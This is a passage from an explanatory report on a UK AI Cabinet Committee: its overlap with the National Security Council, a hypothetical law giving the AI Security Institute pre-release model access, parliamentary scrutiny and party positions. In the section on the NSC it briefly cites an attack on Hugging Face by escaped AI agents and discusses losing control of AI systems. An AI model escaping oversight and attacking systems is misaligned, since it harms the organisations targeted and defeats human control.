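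The rules also do not deal with Vallance's direct access to Burnham. If they settled a question in private, other ministers could arrive at the meeting to find that the chair had already made up his mind. This is a common complaint about cabinet committees, and it would be hard to prevent here because Burnham both receives Vallance's reports and chairs the committee. But his dual role also makes a lasting conflict between the Taskforce and the committee unlikely, since he can end one whenever he has time to deal with it.

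### Overlap with the National Security Council and the cyber security bodies

The NSC could claim much of the new committee's work on safety. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, has said that "rogue actors" are interested in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. AISI studies some of the same dangers. If it found that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, either the NSC or the new committee might reasonably expect to discuss the result.

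Official documents do not say which of them would. The November release does not mention the NSC, and the July fact sheet does not cover its role in AI. Ministers could leave hostile states and terrorists to the NSC and give the AI Cabinet Committee the risk of losing control of AI systems. That split would work for a stolen model or a research project on human oversight, but less well for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents. If a British department were attacked this way, ministers might not know for days whether they were dealing with a foreign government, criminals or somebody's experiment. They would probably handle the emergency through COBR, the crisis meetings that ministers and officials hold in the Cabinet Office, and decide later which committee should consider the lessons.

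The choice matters because different people would attend. The heads of the intelligence agencies normally attend the NSC, which is used to handling secret material. The AI Cabinet Committee is more likely to include ministers who know what a new safeguard would cost business or public services. Burnham can put the same item before both, or invite ministers from one to the other, and as chair he is well placed to notice when they are about to disagree.

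Responsibility for the government's own cyber security is also divided, partly because it has moved so often. In June 2025 Starmer transferred it from the Cabinet Office to DSIT so that the Government Digital Service could combine it with its other work (Starmer, 2025, *Machinery of Government*). Thirteen months later Burnham moved both the Government Digital Service and cyber security to DCMS.

After the attack on the DWP, however, Burnham asked Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary, to commission the review of all departments' defences. This makes sense, since she can get answers from every department faster than Nandy can. But the release does not specify who will act on the findings. Nandy is responsible for the policy, each department for its own systems, the National Cyber Security Centre for advice and the Treasury for the money. If the review recommended replacing old systems across Whitehall,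 a cabinet committee would have to decide which department went first. That committee could again be either the AI Cabinet Committee or the NSC.

### A hypothetical example: access to models before release

Suppose, hypothetically, that the government wanted to require every frontier AI developer to give AISI access to a new model before releasing it in Britain.

Narayan would probably sign the paper, perhaps jointly with Haigh, because the Cabinet Office is responsible for both AI strategy and AISI. The Taskforce's officials could draft it with technical advice from AISI. They would need to define a frontier model and specify how early the developer must provide it and what AISI may do with it. A right to test the finished product for a week would be much less useful than a right to test the model for two months with its safeguards off.

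Reynolds would be the most likely opponent. His department is supposed to attract AI investment, and he could argue that companies would launch their models later in Britain or build their data centres elsewhere. He could cite an estimate in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade. Narayan could cite the same report in reply, because it lists the lack of legal powers to get access to models as one of ten gaps. But Narayan is also a minister in Reynolds's department, which would make his position awkward.

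Healey would ask about the cost. AISI can currently choose which models to test, but if the law made testing a condition of release, it would need enough staff and computing power to test every model on time. Otherwise companies would have to wait for AISI, as Reynolds had warned. He might not expect the meeting to change much, given his earlier criticism of cabinet committees.

Officials could give the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, good reasons to argue for or against a British AI law. He might worry about the United States, where most of the affected companies are based and where Trump opposes restraints on AI. A law could antagonise Washington before negotiations on the Manchester Compact had properly started, or it could give other countries a model for the compact. Miliband is also responsible for GCHQ, whose cyber security staff would like to know about a powerful hacking model before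 criminals can use it.

Nandy's view would depend on who enforced the duty. If Ofcom did, her department would have to oversee that work while also taking a proposed social media ban for teenagers through Parliament. Mahmood would probably support early access, since it could warn the police about new kinds of fraud. Ministers who run public services might object if testing delayed tools they wanted to buy.

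The committee could approve the plan, reject it or narrow it. A compromise might cover only the largest developers and give AISI 30 days, after which the developers could release the model even if AISI had not finished. The committee could also decide which minister would take charge of the bill. Once Burnham had summed up in favour, Reynolds could not tell an investor that he disagreed with the policy.

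Ministers could immediately ask companies to sign voluntary agreements with fixed deadlines, or have AISI publish a list of which developers had given it access and which had refused. They could also make access a condition of some government contracts.

An enforceable duty would need an Act of Parliament. English judges ruled in 1610 that the Crown could not create new offences by proclamation, and a cabinet committee can't either. The Act would have to set penalties and give a minister, a regulator or AISI itself the power to demand access. The ministers who manage the government's legislative programme would have to find time for it, and MPs and peers could amend it.

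The hypothetical law would also depart from the approach Burnham inherited. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark replied for Starmer's government that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Under that approach, a health regulator checks an AI tool when a hospital uses it, whereas the hypothetical law would put a duty on the developer before anyone had used the model. Clark said "most", so ministers could present frontier models as the exception.

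Even an Act would depend partly on foreign companies' cooperation. Parliament can regulate foreign companies that serve people in Britain, as it did in the Online Safety Act, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee therefore overstates the legal limits when it describes the American and Chinese firms that develop most of the leading models as beyond "the UK's jurisdictional reach". The problem is mainly practical. An American company could keep its model out of Britain, or provide it too late and with too little information for the tests to be of much use. A Chinese developer with no staff or property in Britain could publish an open-weight model online and ignore the fine.

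If a duty applied only before a British release, a company could also use a powerful model internally in California for months without triggering it. The committee of MPs treats such internal use as a separate gap.

The MPs warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The hypothetical law would guarantee only early access, so a developer could still release a model that AISI thought was dangerous. Ministers who wanted to prevent that would have to take a much more controversial proposal back to the AI Cabinet Committee. The government normally has two months to answer a select committee's report, so its reply, due in mid-January 2027, may show whether it is considering a power to require early access or to block releases.

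### What Parliament can find out

No select committee has the specific job of scrutinising the AI Cabinet Committee. MPs and peers can question its likely members separately, mostly through the select committees that cover those members' departments.

| Parliamentary committee | Whom it can question about AI |
|---|---|
| Liaison Committee | The prime minister |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Reynolds, Narayan and their officials |
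| Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee | Haigh, Romeo and other Cabinet Office officials |
| Culture, Media and Sport Committee | Nandy and Ofcom |
| Treasury Committee | Healey |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Any minister whose policy affects human rights; it has taken evidence from the AI minister |
| Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy | Ministers and officials involved in the NSC's work |
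| Intelligence and Security Committee | GCHQ, including the National Cyber Security Centre, mostly in private |

Because Burnham chairs the AI Cabinet Committee himself, MPs will have fewer chances to question its chair than if he had chosen Haigh. The Liaison Committee questions prime ministers "usually three times a year", according to Beyond the Vote's *Liaison Committee (Commons)*, and those sessions also have to cover other subjects, which leaves less time for AI. Prime ministers rarely appear before other select committees.

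The boundaries between the other committees are fairly flexible. Byrne's committee formally examines BIST and its associated public bodies, but in October it questioned the director of AISI and the permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office. Narayan had ended his September letter to Byrne by saying he looked forward to meeting him that month. He may have done so privately, but the government sent only officials to the hearing. The Lords Science and Technology Committee heard no government witnesses when it took evidence on the July reorganisation. Its page *Machinery of Government changes* lists six outside experts who appeared on 15 September, including Sir Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society.

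Divided responsibilities can make it harder to get a full answer. Onwurah's letter of 4 September asked Narayan four questions about AI safety and four about Matt Clifford's two jobs. On 18 September she received a reply from Chris McDonald, the science minister in BIST. He dealt only with Clifford and told her that Narayan would write separately about safety (McDonald, 2026).

Onwurah's letter about Clifford did bring new details into the open, though it may not have caused his resignation. He resigned as chair of ARIA on 6 September, two days after the letter, saying he did not want his job at Anthropic to distract from the agency's work. McDonald let him stay until 6 November to help with the handover, and set out rules to keep him away from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. McDonald also disclosed that officials had known about the new job since 31 July and had agreed an earlier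 set of safeguards in August.

A cabinet committee's decisions are harder to investigate. MPs can ask what the government's policy is, why ministers chose it and how much it will cost, but the committee's part in it is normally confidential. If ministers had rejected the hypothetical plan for early access, Narayan would have to defend that decision in public, even if he had written the paper supporting the plan.

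AISI's directors would not be free to tell MPs what they had advised either, because they are officials, who give evidence on behalf of ministers. De Zoete and Burnikell's letter to Burnham is public because he asked AISI to publish it. He could keep the next one private, particularly if he had decided not to follow its advice.

Journalists and campaigners can ask for the committee's papers under the Freedom of Information Act. The government can refuse requests for communications between ministers unless the public interest in releasing them outweighs the public interest in confidentiality, and it usually argues that it doesn't. The papers should normally reach the National Archives after 20 years, or in about 2047 for the committee's first meetings.

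## Responses in the first week and the dispute over what the committee can achieve

Few people seem to have commented on the AI Cabinet Committee in the week after Burnham announced it. Most of the reaction was to his warning about AI, the attack on the DWP or his plans for the G20, and no opposition party or campaign group appears to have issued a statement on the committee. The dispute over what it can achieve is therefore largely a dispute about AI policy in which most people took their positions before the committee existed.

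### Reactions to the warning and to the committee

Self wrote one sentence about the committee. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried did not mention it, and Woollacott led with the prospect of AI operating without human control. Xinhua, however, put the committee in its headline. Journalists had few details of the committee to report, and a prime minister warning of a "dangerous tipping point" is a bigger story than a change to the machinery of government.

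The select committee chairs who responded at the hearing also discussed the warning and the four principles. Hillier called the developments "very significant" and the principles "very clear", though Burnham had left many terms undefined. Byrne claimed some of the credit for the principles, writing in his introduction to the transcript that evening that his committee's November report had "set out many of the principles the PM picked up today".

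Think tanks and magazines asked that week what the government could do in practice. The Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* is about how Burnham's government can handle the risks of AI. In *Is Burnham ready for the rise of AI?*, an episode of the Institute's podcast, Alex Hern of *The Economist* discussed how far any leader can prepare a country for sudden disruption from AI. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, an article for *The Week*, doubted that Burnham would keep to his timetable for global safeguards, which Barker wrote "could shift dramatically", judging by Burnham's first four months in office.

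### What ministers did next

Ministers spent much of the week on the DWP attack. Barker reported that on 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against such attacks. This is sensible advice for anyone whose bank might go offline, but it would not have helped someone trying to claim universal credit that week, because the attack had disrupted the department that pays the benefit.

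The advice also shows why ministers might want a committee, since it involves work that Narayan is not in charge of. The Treasury and the financial regulators are responsible for making banks more resilient, and the DWP is responsible for making benefits more resilient.

Governments do not normally announce cabinet committee meetings, so the lack of news about a first meeting that week is poor evidence that the committee was inactive.

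### Where the parties stand

*Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (PoliticsHome, 2026), published on 4 December, began with Burnham's warning. The parties were not neatly divided. Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the most powerful models, but Burnham's government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated law. The Conservative Lord Harper said in June that he opposed a single AI regulator, though he was one peer speaking before Burnham took office. The Liberal Democrats have pressed the government hardest on AISI. Davey asked about the model Anthropic had reportedly withheld, and Clement-Jones asked about the effect of breaking up DSIT.

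AISI itself has support from both main parties. Speaking to MPs, Burnham, the Labour prime minister, gave "credit to Rishi Sunak", a former Conservative prime minister, for the institute's existence.

One of the sharpest disagreements is between Burnham and Alex Sobel, a fellow Labour MP who wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham in September to back the ban, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach. Sobel also chairs a select committee, and the Liaison Committee lists him among the MPs present on 30 November.

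Burnham's stated position has since moved closer to Sobel's. He now says that humans must "always retain control over AI systems", and AISI has told him there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work for much more capable ones. If he applied his principle strictly, no company could build a superintelligent system until somebody had shown how to control it. Sobel would prohibit such a system because of what it can do, while Burnham would presumably allow it if people could control it. That difference would matter a great deal if safety research succeeded, but until then both policies would rule out the same systems. Under a looser reading, a company would only have to say that it was in control, which would be nothing like a ban.

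### Whether coordination can replace legislation

The rights groups that wrote to Burnham in November want a law, and Byrne's committee lists the lack of legal powers over AI companies among the gaps in Britain's protection. Neither was writing about the AI Cabinet Committee, but their argument applies to it, because it can bind ministers but not the companies that build frontier AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in its release only that Burnham has "asked" those companies to be transparent and responsible.

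The argument is weaker where the government itself uses AI. The Open Rights Group's *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI*, a September petition, calls for bans on systems that claim to predict crime, on mass facial recognition and on AI that makes decisions about asylum or welfare. The Home Office and the DWP handle asylum and welfare, so the committee could tell them, without waiting for Parliament, to stop using AI for those decisions.

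Even then, a law would do more for the people affected. Ministers can make and reverse a committee's decisions in private. An asylum seeker could not go to court to enforce a decision recorded in confidential minutes, and would probably never learn of it. The committee also has no authority over a private landlord who uses AI to choose tenants.

Before Burnham took office, the government said in a ministerial answer, republished by Parallel Parliament, that it would legislate on AI "where needed", based on evidence of serious gaps. Narayan was no more specific in September, when he said the full range of interventions was under consideration.

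Waiting for evidence is normally good practice, because a law written too early can miss the real problem. But waiting is harder to defend if AISI is right that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may come only after it starts. The government also already has some evidence of a gap, from reports that two companies had become reluctant to let AISI test their latest models.

A better defence of the committee is that ministers have to agree on a bill before they can introduce one. In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Cabinet committees exist to settle such questions, and the government had none dedicated to these at the time. If disagreement between ministers held up legislation, the AI Cabinet Committee may be the quickest route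 to a law. But the committee could just as easily agree to wait for the Manchester Compact, in which case the critics would be right.

### Whether one committee can serve both growth and safety

Nobody prominent seems to have objected publicly to the committee's double purpose, but there are reasons to worry about it. The Open Rights Group, a campaign group, says Starmer "succumbed to pressure from Big Tech" and put growth ahead of people's rights. That is the group's account of his motives, but he never introduced the AI law his party had promised. The remit Burnham gave the AI Taskforce in July was also about public services, growth and prosperity.

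Britain has had trouble before with making one body both promote an industry and regulate it. The Ministry of Agriculture used to be responsible for supporting farmers and for keeping food safe. Its handling of BSE, or "mad cow disease", damaged public trust, and in 2000 Tony Blair's government moved responsibility for food safety to a new Food Standards Agency. By analogy, ministers who want AI investment should not also judge whether a model is safe.

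The analogy supports making AISI more independent, but it does not show that Britain needs two cabinet committees. The Food Standards Agency can give ministers its own assessment of a risk and publish its advice, but ministers still decide how much cost to impose on farmers and shops. Somebody has to make the same choice about AI. If separate committees handled growth and safety, their disagreements would probably go to Burnham anyway, and ministers on each side would have less chance to hear the other's case.

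AISI is part of the prime minister's office, and it published its November letter because Burnham asked it to. If it could publish its findings without permission, ministers on a joint committee would find it harder to play down a risk for the sake of investment. Kyle said in 2024 that a bill would give AISI more independence, so greater independence was once government policy.

Burnham's priorities may also differ from Starmer's. He told MPs that what he had been hearing in preparation for the G20 pointed to "a change in our posture" on AI. The committee's first decisions would be better evidence of such a change than its stated purpose, but the public may never find out what they were.

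### Whether the prime minister has enough time

The AI Cabinet Committee depends on the prime minister, so its work may suffer when he is busy. No critic appears to have made this argument, but it follows from how such committees work and from Burnham's other commitments, which include a year of G20 diplomacy.

Boris Johnson's cabinet committee on climate change is a discouraging precedent. He announced it in October 2019 and said he would chair it. The following February Claire O'Neill, whom he had just removed as president of the COP26 climate summit, complained in a letter to him that it had not met once. She was angry about losing her job, and a general election had taken up part of those months. The committee did eventually meet, but well after Johnson had got the credit for setting it up.

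Delay could matter more for AI than for most subjects. In July the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko, speaking about the break-up of DSIT, told the Lords that 12 months was "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", Computer Weekly reported. At that rate a new generation arrives about every four months, so a committee that met once a quarter would meet little more than once per generation.

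Burnham does not need to hold a meeting for every decision. Ministers can agree on most things by letter, and officials can do the preparation. He would mainly settle the few disputes that nobody else can, such as one between Reynolds and Narayan over a new duty on AI companies. If Haigh chaired the committee instead, the loser might well appeal to Burnham afterwards, so he would not necessarily save much time.

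His involvement also gives other ministers a reason to take the work seriously. Departments are less likely to send a junior minister or a vague paper to a meeting that the prime minister is chairing. But this authority lasts only while he is in office. Truss dropped Johnson's National Science and Technology Council within weeks of replacing him, and a future prime minister could drop Burnham's committee more easily than repeal an Act of Parliament.

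### Whether Britain can influence companies based abroad

Byrne's committee has stressed that few leading AI developers are within Britain's legal reach, and Krasodomski of Chatham House thinks Burnham's international plan needs American and Chinese support. US policy is the more immediate problem. ABC News reported that Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top priority. The American counterpart of AISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, so the US government has publicly endorsed advancing a technology that some British MPs want to ban.

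Burnham replies that the companies themselves want governments to step in. He told Byrne that people in the labs were worried about the lack of guardrails, and that his four principles could start "a conversation about global guardrails", because everyone would then be "talking the same language". Some companies probably do want this, since a company that fears its rivals will cut corners has good reason to support rules that bind them all. But a rule that applied only in Britain would not stop rivals from cutting corners elsewhere, so the company might still resist it.

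AISI gives Britain some influence of a different kind. Other governments have reason to listen to it because it is far better funded than its American counterpart, and companies may value its help in finding faults before their customers do. But its knowledge would soon be out of date if companies stopped sharing their latest models.

Britain also has more legal power than the pessimists suggest. The European Union's AI Act already places duties on developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, and Parliament could pass a similar law. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million, so a company would lose less by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU. But few would give up a rich country of 70 million over a modest testing requirement.

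A cabinet committee could help by coordinating what Britain offers AI companies. They want electricity and planning permission for data centres, visas for their staff and contracts with public services, which they get from different parts of government. Ministers could agree, for example, to give a developer a place in an AI growth zone only if it let AISI test its models before release. This would affect only companies that want to expand in Britain, and those that could expand in other countries might build their data centres there instead.

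The United States could also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. The chancellor and the business secretary would have to weigh that risk against the benefit of earlier access to a model, as would Burnham, who needs Trump's agreement for the Manchester Compact.
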